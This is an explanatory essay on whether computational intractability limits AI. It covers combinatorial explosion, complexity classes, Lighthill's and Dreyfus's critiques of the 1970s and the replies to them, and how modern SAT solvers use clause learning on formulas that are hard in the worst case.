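# What the combinatorial explosion of the 1970s implies for claims that intractability limits advanced AI

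## What is a combinatorial explosion, and what makes a problem intractable?

A combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to examine as a problem gets larger. A chess player looking one move ahead has a few dozen options to weigh, and one looking ten moves ahead has thousands of trillions. The idea matters in the history of artificial intelligence because early programs worked largely by search, trying possibilities until one met the goal. In the early 1970s critics concluded that the explosion put general machine intelligence out of reach, most famously the mathematician James Lighthill in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council.

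Some people today use computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem demands as it grows, to make a related argument. They claim that the hardness of certain problems will keep machines from matching people, or will limit how far machines can surpass them. An "intractability argument" here means any argument that infers a limit on AI from the computational hardness of a problem. Such arguments depend heavily on the word "hard", which has an exact meaning in complexity theory that is narrower than its everyday one.

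### How fast the possibilities grow

If a search has b choices at each step, the number of possible paths multiplies by b each time, reaching b^d after d steps. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) means examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines of play, and looking eight moves ahead means examining more than two trillion. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field submitted in 1960, Marvin Minsky estimated that searching every path would involve some 10^40 move choices in checkers and some 10^120 in chess. He thought that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to complete the chess search, and concluded that better hardware alone would not be enough.

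The arithmetic supports Minsky's point. The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, notes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. A chess program that examines every line can look only about eight moves further ahead with a trillionfold speed-up, because 35^8 is just over two trillion.

Complexity theorists' favourite example is the satisfiability problem. A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, using "and", "or" and "not". The problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (not-y or z)" is true whenever y and z are both true. Three variables allow eight assignments, and each further variable doubles the count, so n variables allow 2^n. If a computer checks every assignment,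 making it a trillion times faster lets it handle only about 40 more variables in the same time.

A better algorithm can help more than a better machine. 3-SAT is a restricted form of satisfiability in which every clause of the formula must hold and each clause offers at most three alternatives. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a method for it whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n, according to the mathematician John D. Cook in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). The table shows how long a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need at several rates of growth.

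| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Gain from a computer a trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | n becomes 10,000 times larger |
| 1.618^n | 0.1 microseconds | 28 seconds | 25,000 years | n grows by 57 |
| 2^n | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years | n grows by 40 |
| 35^n | 32 days | 5 × 10^60 years | 8 × 10^137 years | n grows by 8 |

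At 100 variables, the 1985 method does the work of a computer 1.6 billion times faster. Yet it too explodes, only later.

### P, NP, NP-hard and EXPTIME

Complexity theory builds on the difference between the top row of the table and the others. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or 50n^3. It runs in exponential time if the input size appears in the exponent, as in 2^n. Theorists call a problem intractable when no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. In practice, an intractable problem is one that needs more computing time than anyone could supply once the input is moderately large. The two senses usually coincide, but an algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial and still useless.

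P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether a road map connects a given set of towns. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Satisfiability is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a given assignment satisfies the formula. Every problem in P is also in NP.

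The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more familiar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, in which Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. Finding such a group is much harder, because a network of three billion users contains more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. If the group size stays at 300, trying them all takes polynomial time, but the exponent is about 300. The problem becomes NP-hard, in the sense below, when the group size may grow with the network.

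A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows that a computer can quickly translate any instance of any NP problem (an instance is one particular case, such as one formula or one map) into an instance of the problem in question with the same answer. A fast exact algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. Small changes to a problem can affect how hard it is. For example, satisfiability is NP-hard with three alternatives per clause but in P with two.

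Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such algorithms exist (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). An NP-hard problem therefore has a fast exact algorithm only if thousands of other problems do too, and researchers have failed to find fast algorithms for those problems for half a century.

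Some problems are provably intractable, whether or not P equals NP. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the exponent may be a polynomial in n. It contains all of NP, since an algorithm with exponential time can try every candidate solution and check each one. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that one of these problems is deciding which side can force a win from a given position in chess generalised to an n-by-n board.

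### What a hardness proof leaves out

Hardness proofs of this kind cover all instances of a problem as the size of the instances grows without limit. They usually concern exact answers in the worst case, meaning the time an algorithm needs on the hardest instances of each size. They may therefore not show how hard the problem is when the instances are restricted, limited in size or typical, or when an approximate answer is enough.

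Intractability results don't apply to a single instance of a problem. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem is about chess generalized to boards of every size, but people play on one board of 64 squares. That board allows a finite number of positions, so in theory one enormous table could settle them all by look-up, and complexity theory counts the game as trivial even though nobody could build the table. The theorem implies nothing about 64-square chess, including how well a program might play it.

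Typical instances of a problem may be far easier than the worst. An algorithm's average case is the time it needs on typical instances, drawn from a stated distribution. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of merge sort, which never needs more than about n log n steps, and quicksort, which can need n^2 on an unlucky ordering. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps versus a trillion. Programmers often prefer quicksort anyway, because bad orderings are rare and it is usually faster. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found provably shortest tours for instances of up to 85,900 cities. This does not make every NP-hard problem easy in practice. Cryptographers look for problems whose random instances are also hard, since a code that resisted attack only in the worst case would be worthless. Showing that typical instances are hard takes a separate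 argument from a worst-case proof.

Finding a nearly optimal answer may take much less computation than finding the best one. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour. For certain problems, however, finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

The theory also leaves out constant factors, because it describes only how the number of steps grows with the input size n. At n = 1,000, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps needs about 21,000 steps, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30.

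A result from October 2026 shows how wide this gap can be. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT cannot be solved faster than 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. If so, better algorithms could lower the base of the exponential but never eliminate it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 raised to a power of order n log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

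The fall of this theoretical barrier changes nothing for anyone with a formula to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the new algorithm differs from trying every assignment only when the variables and clauses number at least 2^131,071, a figure with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits into any computer, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. Conversely, a barrier can stand in theory while programs routinely get past it on the inputs people have.

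### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and complexity tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a method runs into a combinatorial explosion, that a problem is hard, and that an agent is limited.

To show that a method explodes, one counts its steps. Minsky's 10^120 is such a count for exhaustive search, and it doesn't show how many steps other methods need. The number of possibilities is a poor guide to the difficulty of finding the best one. Suppose an engineer wants to link 20 towns with the least total length of cable. There are 20^18 ways to do it without redundant links, about 2.6 × 10^23, which is far too many to list. But a simple rule finds the best network: keep adding the shortest remaining link that does not close a loop. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November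 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a deterministic algorithm for this problem whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Finding the shortest round trip through the same 20 towns is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, even though there are only about 6 × 10^16 round trips, millions of times fewer than there are networks.

To show that a problem is hard, one must say something about every possible method. This takes either a translation of the kind that establishes NP-hardness or a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve the problem with less than a stated amount of resources. The determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, have almost the same definition. Each is a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, which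 makes 2.4 × 10^18 terms for a 20-by-20 grid. Half of the determinant's terms have a minus sign, and none of the permanent's do. Because of the signs, a textbook procedure can compute the determinant in a few thousand operations. For the permanent, Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough, as Computational Complexity and Aaronson both describe. This lower bound covers only calculations built from those two operations, not everything a computer can do.

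To show that an agent is limited, one must also show that it has to solve the hard problem, in the general and exact form that the theorem covers, to do whatever is in dispute. If the claim is that machines will not surpass people, one must also show that people do not face the same limit. A proof that a problem is hard applies to any reasoner that works by computation, and human mathematicians have no known exemption. Aaronson makes this point about P and NP in a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, writing that the question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". The same objection applies to an argument by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, that because some mathematical problems are provably hard, people who work at the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

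Tractable problems can also limit an agent. Multiplication is in P, and the method schoolchildren learn runs in polynomial time. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers that way takes 10,000 single-digit products, which a phone computes in well under a thousandth of a second. A person computing one product a second would need nearly three hours, and would then have to add up the results.

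## What did critics conclude from the explosion in the early 1970s?

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund artificial intelligence research, and it asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and had made his name in the study of fluids. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, finished in July 1972, and stressed that his was a lay person's view. In 1973 the council published the *Lighthill Report* together with comments from four other scientists.

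Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. The first was automation, which builds machines for particular jobs such as reading handwriting. The second used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He called the third "building robots", a label he also applied to programs that play games, solve puzzles or hold conversations. He saw its purpose as connecting the other two and making AI a single subject, and he judged it most harshly.

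### Lighthill's argument

Most researchers Lighthill consulted admitted that the field had fallen far short of the hopes of 1950 and 1960. Lighthill singled out one general cause, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He used the term for the growth in the number of ways a program can combine items of knowledge as it stores more of them. He gave no figures, but a program with 1,000 facts can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and one with 10,000 facts can form 167 billion triples. If a program can combine any number of facts, 1,000 facts allow 2^1000 combinations, a number with 302 digits.

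Theorem proving was Lighthill's clearest example of the combinatorial explosion. Logicians had shown that every valid statement of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", has a proof. A program that works through all possible proofs will therefore eventually prove any valid statement, and in the 1950s this raised hopes of a general reasoning machine. Lighthill wrote that the explosion had ended those hopes by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The arithmetic of exhaustive search in chess supports his claim.

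Heuristics did work, but Lighthill thought their success proved less than researchers supposed. He defined a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem at hand. A chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote from their own knowledge of the game. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer added speed and reliability. He said much the same of DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He praised it as an excellent example of successful work, but credited its success to the detailed chemistry its makers had put into it.

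A program that could learn this knowledge would avoid the objection, but Lighthill thought that learning also ran into the combinatorial explosion. Programs that learned to recognise words by hearing more and more speakers seemed feasible to him only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He added that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess.

The table gives his verdicts on particular tasks, most of which machines now do well.

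| Task | Lighthill's verdict in 1972 | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Print was surprisingly hard; handwriting was "completely out of reach" | None beyond the poor record |
| Recognising speech | Success only with very small vocabularies; money spent on ordinary speech "wholly wasted" | Learning explodes as the vocabulary grows |
| Translating | Enormous sums spent for very little useful result | Translation needs detailed knowledge of the subject matter |
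| Proving theorems | Early hopes disappointed | The explosion cancels gains in computer power |
| Playing chess | The level of an English county club player; masters win easily | Positions vastly outnumber what a computer can examine |
| Seeing and handling objects | Little hope of approaching human ability | Heavy use of computer time and formidable engineering |
| Conversing in English | Impressive within a tiny artificial world | The explosion would "violently" oppose anything wider |
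| Solving problems in general | Performance "always disappointing" | Logical methods explode, and heuristics need human knowledge of each subject |

Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion directly for the failures in speech, theorem proving, conversation and general problem solving, and in effect for those in chess. He gave other reasons for the trouble with translation and robots. So his "general cause" covered perhaps half of the record he described, and he supported it with experience rather than a theorem.

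A program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had made some of Lighthill's correspondents optimistic again. It used ordinary English to discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top, and it could rearrange them. Lighthill admired the program, but noted that a large computer could only just sustain a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected the same methods to fail in a larger world.

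### What he forecast, and what happened to funding

Lighthill forecast the next 25 years and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. He expected the work on automation and on the brain to make substantial progress, each by moving closer to its own field of application. He expected robot-building to lose prestige and then money, and AI to break apart as a field. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it "unrealistic to expect highly generalised systems" in the 20th century that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge. He was answering scientists who had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000.

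Lighthill therefore reached two conclusions: general methods fail on problems of realistic size, and AI is not one coherent field. He did not claim that AI is impossible, though people often say he did. He came closest when he wrote that the brain's capacity to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". His argument from the explosion could not have established impossibility, because he described the explosion as an obstacle to any self-organising system with a large store of knowledge, and a human being is such a system. His forecast for the century was correct about general systems, since today's general-purpose learning programs date from the 2020s.

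The *Lighthill Report* contained no costed recommendations, and the published version left out Lighthill's remarks on British research. According to the historical overview that now accompanies it, the report still provoked a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and in the council. This lasted almost a decade, though research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982, with a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" whose findings became part of the government's Alvey Programme for computing.

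### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already drawn a more radical conclusion from the explosion in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, which he expanded into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Dreyfus saw early success with simple tasks, followed by stagnation, in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. His main example was chess. A program can't follow every line of play, so it must prune the tree of possible moves. He argued that every pruning rule then in use either threw away some good moves or let the tree grow explosively.

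Dreyfus argued that people avoid this dilemma because they search very little. Chess players examine fewer than 100 positions before a move. They first notice that some part of the board looks promising or dangerous, and only then work through the variations. Dreyfus attributed this noticing to "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of the whole board that directs attention without piece-by-piece inspection. He named two other human abilities that serve a similar purpose: telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and tolerating ambiguity. He thought that a digital computer could have none of the three because it must treat every item of information as separate and explicit.

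The difficulty was worse in everyday situations. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. Occasionally the outcome depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine would never finish checking every factor that might matter, but if it ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

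Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as noughts and crosses. They would make only limited progress in complex formal systems such as chess, and none in the informal activities of ordinary life, including the use of language. Significant advances there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the brain. This conclusion goes much further than Lighthill's because it has no time limit. But Dreyfus did not deny that a machine of some kind could be intelligent.

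Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He mainly objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a sign that the problem had no solution. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer had to read a long list from the top to find an item. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can find one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons.

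Papert also attacked the line Dreyfus drew between chess and checkers. Dreyfus called checkers "simple" because he believed a program could examine every possibility up to 20 moves ahead. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. With those averages, there are about 118,000 six-move sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, and how much it matters depends on the computer. Checkers has about 8 × 10^16 sequences of 20 moves, so a machine that examined a million a second would need some 2,500 years to search them all. Checkers programs played well without such a search.

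Papert pointed out that human gamblers also miss the allergy in the horse race example. Dreyfus was expecting the machine to be infallible and then concluding that it lacked ordinary intelligence. Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

These replies refute the claim that the explosion bars digital computers in principle. They don't explain how a program should decide which of countless everyday facts to consider, and nobody in the field claimed to know. Minsky and Papert wrote in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, that programs did well on puzzles and games but "hardly approach the competence of a small child" on tasks that required some understanding of space, time or people's desires. They blamed the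 difficulty of collecting and organising knowledge.

### Complexity theory enters the debate

Lighthill and Dreyfus both argued from the performance of existing programs. A mathematical argument would have to cover programs that nobody had yet written, and the tools for making one were new. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for recognising tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, theorem proving is therefore intractable in the worst case even in propositional logic, which lacks "all" and "some".

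Michael Rabin, who shared the 1976 Turing Award, was among the complexity theorists who turned to AI. He had helped to found the study of lower bounds. The memorial notice *Michael Rabin Passed Away on April 14, 2026* (2026) describes one of his early results, from 1972, about programs that reach a decision by testing a series of linear expressions. He presented *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence* (1974) to the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing in Stockholm.

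The practical importance of such theorems was already in dispute. In *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, Meyer (1974) discussed two objections to the distinction between problems that some procedure can decide and problems that none can. One is that people care about only finitely many mathematical statements, so a theorem about infinitely many is irrelevant. The other is that knowing a procedure exists is no use if the procedure is too slow.

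The complaint about slowness supports the critics, since it describes what had happened to general theorem provers. The point about finite numbers counts against them, because a proof of intractability also covers infinitely many instances. Philosophers still debate the matter. In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) present an updated version of the argument, based on results from computability and complexity theory, that discovering proofs is inherently difficult, and examine how recent AI methods bear on it.

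### How AI researchers replied

AI researchers agreed that the explosion was real but objected that Lighthill had presented an old problem as a recent discovery. John McCarthy, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) that the field had recognised the problem "from the beginning". The record supports him. Minsky had published his count of chess moves more than a decade earlier, and Dreyfus himself had quoted a 1950s paper that described chess as "search in a space of exponentially growing possibilities". McCarthy conceded, however, that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

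McCarthy also thought that Lighthill had misunderstood heuristics. The word usually means any device that reduces the explosion, whether or not it consists of stored human expertise. In the comments published with the report, Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that it did not matter whether a person supplied the heuristics, because one aim of the research was to find out how a program can represent and use them.

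Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, gave two everyday examples of heuristics, looking for a letter from the council in the file with the council's name on it and going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. Neither always works. Needham added that Lighthill had said little about whether general principles govern the use of heuristics, and he cited one such principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for the shortest path. If a program guides its search by an estimate of the remaining distance, and the estimate is never too high, the path it finds is guaranteed to be the shortest. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

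Lighthill also doubted that heuristics could ever cope with a large store of knowledge. Sutherland called this "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know. But he agreed with Lighthill that no solution was in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics, though they differed over the prospects of finding one.

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973) and described how stored knowledge reduces it. His example was an amine with a long carbon chain, which has 14,715,813 possible structures. DENDRAL's theory of chemical stability, applied to one kind of measurement, cut these to 1,284,792. A second measurement, which revealed the number of methyl groups, reduced the number to one.

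Programs that interpret drawings of solid objects gave a similar result. Each line may represent a convex edge, a concave edge, the boundary of a shadow or something else. The lines at one type of junction could be labelled in roughly 125,000 ways, but only about 70 of these can occur in a real scene.

Michie's third example was a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chequered board of 64, and the solver tries to cover the other 62 with 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares. Searching through the arrangements is laborious on this board and infeasible on a much larger one. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work on any board with sides of even length.

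In each of these cases people had supplied the knowledge, as Lighthill said. Michie acknowledged that nobody had yet written a program that could invent a representation that makes a problem easy. But he cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a counterexample to the idea that a program can only return what its author puts in. It had learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself.

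McCarthy also argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Lighthill had not addressed this point. If McCarthy was right, human players face the explosion too.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University went furthest in using the explosion to support AI. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined the task of intelligence as "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". They took a problem to be something that would require a great deal of search if the solver lacked the intelligence to avoid it. Their simplest example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try one number after another for X, or it could subtract CX and B from both sides and divide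 by A − C, which requires no search.

This is possible only if the problem has structure. Newell and Simon observed that if solutions are scattered at random among the possibilities, no solver can do better than another except by luck. The solver must also be able to detect the structure and use it to choose what to try next. Newell and Simon did not claim that this usually eliminates the explosion. By examining two trillion positions, a chess program that considers 5 plausible moves at each turn instead of 35 can look 17 moves ahead instead of 8, but the number of positions still grows fivefold with each further move.

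A program needs knowledge to search more efficiently. Newell and Simon cited research suggesting that a chess master recognises something like 50,000 patterns of pieces, which allows a grandmaster to explore no more than about 100 branches where programs explored up to a million. They doubted that fast computers would play good chess by brute force, though they noted that no theory ruled it out. Faster machines later played good chess this way. Newell and Simon were also cautious about complexity theory, because few real problems had a simple enough structure to yield theorems about their difficulty. Researchers would have to find out how hard most problems were by building programs and observing them.

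### The verdict as premises

The critics' case rests on six claims:

1. Intelligent behaviour requires a search among possibilities whose number explodes as the problem or the store of knowledge grows.
2. Faster computers can't overcome the explosion, because each gain in speed extends the search only slightly.
3. Only heuristics contain the explosion, and they consist of human knowledge about one kind of problem, which people must put in by hand.
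4. Programs can't acquire such knowledge for themselves on a useful scale, because learning explodes too.
5. No program will therefore be both general and capable.
6. People avoid the explosion by means that no digital computer can use.

Lighthill held the first five claims, though he meant the fifth only as a forecast for the 20th century. Dreyfus held the sixth, and relied on it where Lighthill relied on the third and fourth. The AI researchers accepted the first two claims for unguided searches, and most conceded that the third fairly described their existing programs. They disagreed with Lighthill mainly about the fourth, which concerned learning. A program that can acquire its own knowledge from experience can be general without searching blindly, and the explosion is then no reason to expect it to be weak.

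## How do programs solve problems that are intractable in the worst case?

Satisfiability solvers don't need people to supply knowledge about each kind of problem by hand, which Lighthill thought was the only reason heuristics worked. Engineers translate very different questions into formulas for these solvers, such as whether two circuit designs behave identically or which versions of a set of software packages work together. One solver can handle all of these without any information about circuits or packages, because it works out during the search which combinations are impossible.

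The hardness theorems still hold, and every known solver takes exponential time on some formulas. How much this limits solvers in practice depends on how often those formulas come up.

### Clause learning on a small formula

In the early 1990s, the leading complete SAT solvers (those that always reach an answer, given enough time) used a method from 1962. The solver guesses a value for a variable and works out what the guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to its last guess and tries the other value. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, place the switch to conflict-driven clause learning in the late 1990s. This method also guesses and backtracks, but it records the reason for each failure as a new clause.

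Take a formula with seven variables and five clauses, all of which must hold:

1. not-a or b
2. not-c or d
3. not-e or f
4. not-b or not-e or g
5. not-f or not-g

The solver starts by guessing that a is true. Clause 1 then holds only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. Setting a value because a clause has only one alternative left is called propagation. The solver next guesses that c is true, and clause 2 forces d to be true. Its third guess is that e is true. Clause 3 forces f to be true, and clause 4 forces g to be true because b and e are both true. But clause 5 forbids f and g from both being true, so the solver has hit a conflict.

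The solver now traces the conflict back to its causes. The value of f followed from e alone, and the value of g followed from b and e. So b and e can never both be true, and the solver adds this as clause 6, "not-b or not-e". It then jumps back to the earliest point at which the new clause would have forced a value. That point is just after it set a and b, so it also drops its guess about c, which had nothing to do with the conflict. With b true, clause 6 forces e to be false. If the solver again guesses that c is true, and then that f is true, propagation sets d to true and g to false, and all the clauses hold.

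One failure has eliminated every assignment in which b and e are both true, a quarter of the 128 possible assignments. The saving is larger in bigger formulas. Suppose the solver had guessed values for 20 irrelevant variables between a and e. A program that only ever undid its latest guess could reach the same conflict about a million times, once for each combination of those 20 values, whereas a clause-learning solver would reach it once.

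If a conflict arises when no guess is in force, the formula has no satisfying assignment. The list of learned clauses then amounts to a proof, which a small separate program can check. Practical solvers add refinements such as rules for choosing which variable to guess, frequent restarts that keep the learned clauses, and the deletion of clauses that prove useless. This learning is much narrower than the kind Lighthill doubted, because the clauses a solver learns apply only to the formula it is solving.

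### How large, and why it works

According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), modern solvers can settle formulas with millions of variables and clauses. A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, a number with 301,030 digits.

Size is a poor measure of difficulty, however, and the annual SAT Competition is a better guide to what current programs can solve. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that took part, says that the winner of the main track solved 276 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula on a single processor core. The program mallob-quick solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. The 800-core runs could use five times as much processor time per formula as the 32-core runs, but solved only one more. Dividing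 a search among many cores wastes some of the effort, but the combinatorial explosion is still visible in these figures.

Solvers do well on industrial formulas because the formulas have structure. Circuit designers use modules with few connections between them, and a few decisions determine much of the resulting formula. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman made this idea precise by defining a backdoor as a set of variables whose correct values let simple reasoning, such as propagation, find the rest. In a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of 12. Given those 12 variables, a solver would face at most 4,096 combinations. Real solvers aren't given the backdoor in advance, but they favour variables that keep turning up in conflicts, which helps them find such sets.

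Newell and Simon had set this condition for intelligent search: the problem must have structure, and the solver must be able to detect it. Two well-studied kinds of formula each violate a different half of the condition.

### Where clause learning fails

Random formulas lack structure. To make a random 3-SAT formula, one picks three variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard the formula is to solve. Below about 4.27 clauses per variable, nearly all large formulas are satisfiable, and above it nearly none are. Solving times peak near this ratio, where a solver may have to make many more guesses before it discovers that an early one was wrong. With far fewer clauses, solutions are easy to find, and with far more, a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction.

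In this region, a high average number of satisfying assignments doesn't mean that a given formula has one. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and 4.27n clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^(4.27n) satisfying assignments, or about 1.13^n. For 300 variables the average is about 10^16, yet roughly half of these formulas have no satisfying assignment. A few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions account for the average.

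An unsatisfiable random formula with several hundred variables near this ratio can therefore take a solver longer than an industrial formula with a million variables. Incomplete methods do better when a solution exists. Survey propagation, a technique from statistical physics published in 2002, finds solutions to random formulas with about a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, but it cannot show that a formula has no solution.

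Pigeonhole formulas have plenty of structure, but clause learning can't use it. Such a formula states that, for example, 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing a hole. It needs only 110 variables and 561 clauses, and simple counting shows that it is false. A clause-learning solver reasons by resolution, a rule that takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, removes that variable and merges the rest. Clauses 4 and 5 above give "not-b or not-e or not-f", and combining that with clause 3 gives the learned clause 6. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof that a pigeonhole formula is false grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that reasons only by resolution therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, however well it chooses its guesses.

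Haken's theorem is a lower bound on one family of methods, and some methods outside that family solve the problem easily. In 1976 Stephen Cook had already given short proofs for pigeonhole formulas by allowing the prover to define new variables. A solver can also use the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable and consider only one order of them. This technique, called symmetry breaking, was part of the program that won the parallel track in 2026.

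Parity constraints, which require the number of true variables in a set to be odd or even, cause the same trouble. Green and colleagues point out that clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for them, while Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations, solves them in polynomial time. Elimination doesn't work on other kinds of constraint, though. Fichte and colleagues ran a modern solver on 241 formulas from a challenge of the early 1990s. It solved 225 of them in about five seconds each on average, but large parity problems were among those it failed to finish in 15 minutes.

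### Finding the shortest tour and proving it

To solve the travelling salesman problem exactly, a program must find the shortest tour and prove that no tour is shorter. The best algorithms with a worst-case guarantee take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis doesn't improve on this because translating a tour problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, according to Computational Complexity. For 85,900 cities, 2^n has 25,859 digits. But in 2006 a team that included William Cook of the University of Waterloo solved a chip-making problem of that size exactly, using about 136 years of processor time.

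The proof relies on a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. Each road between two cities gets a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers on the roads at each city must add up to 2. The bound is the smallest possible total length when each road's length is multiplied by its number. Every tour satisfies these conditions, with 1 for each road it uses and 0 for the others, so the bound cannot exceed the length of the shortest one.

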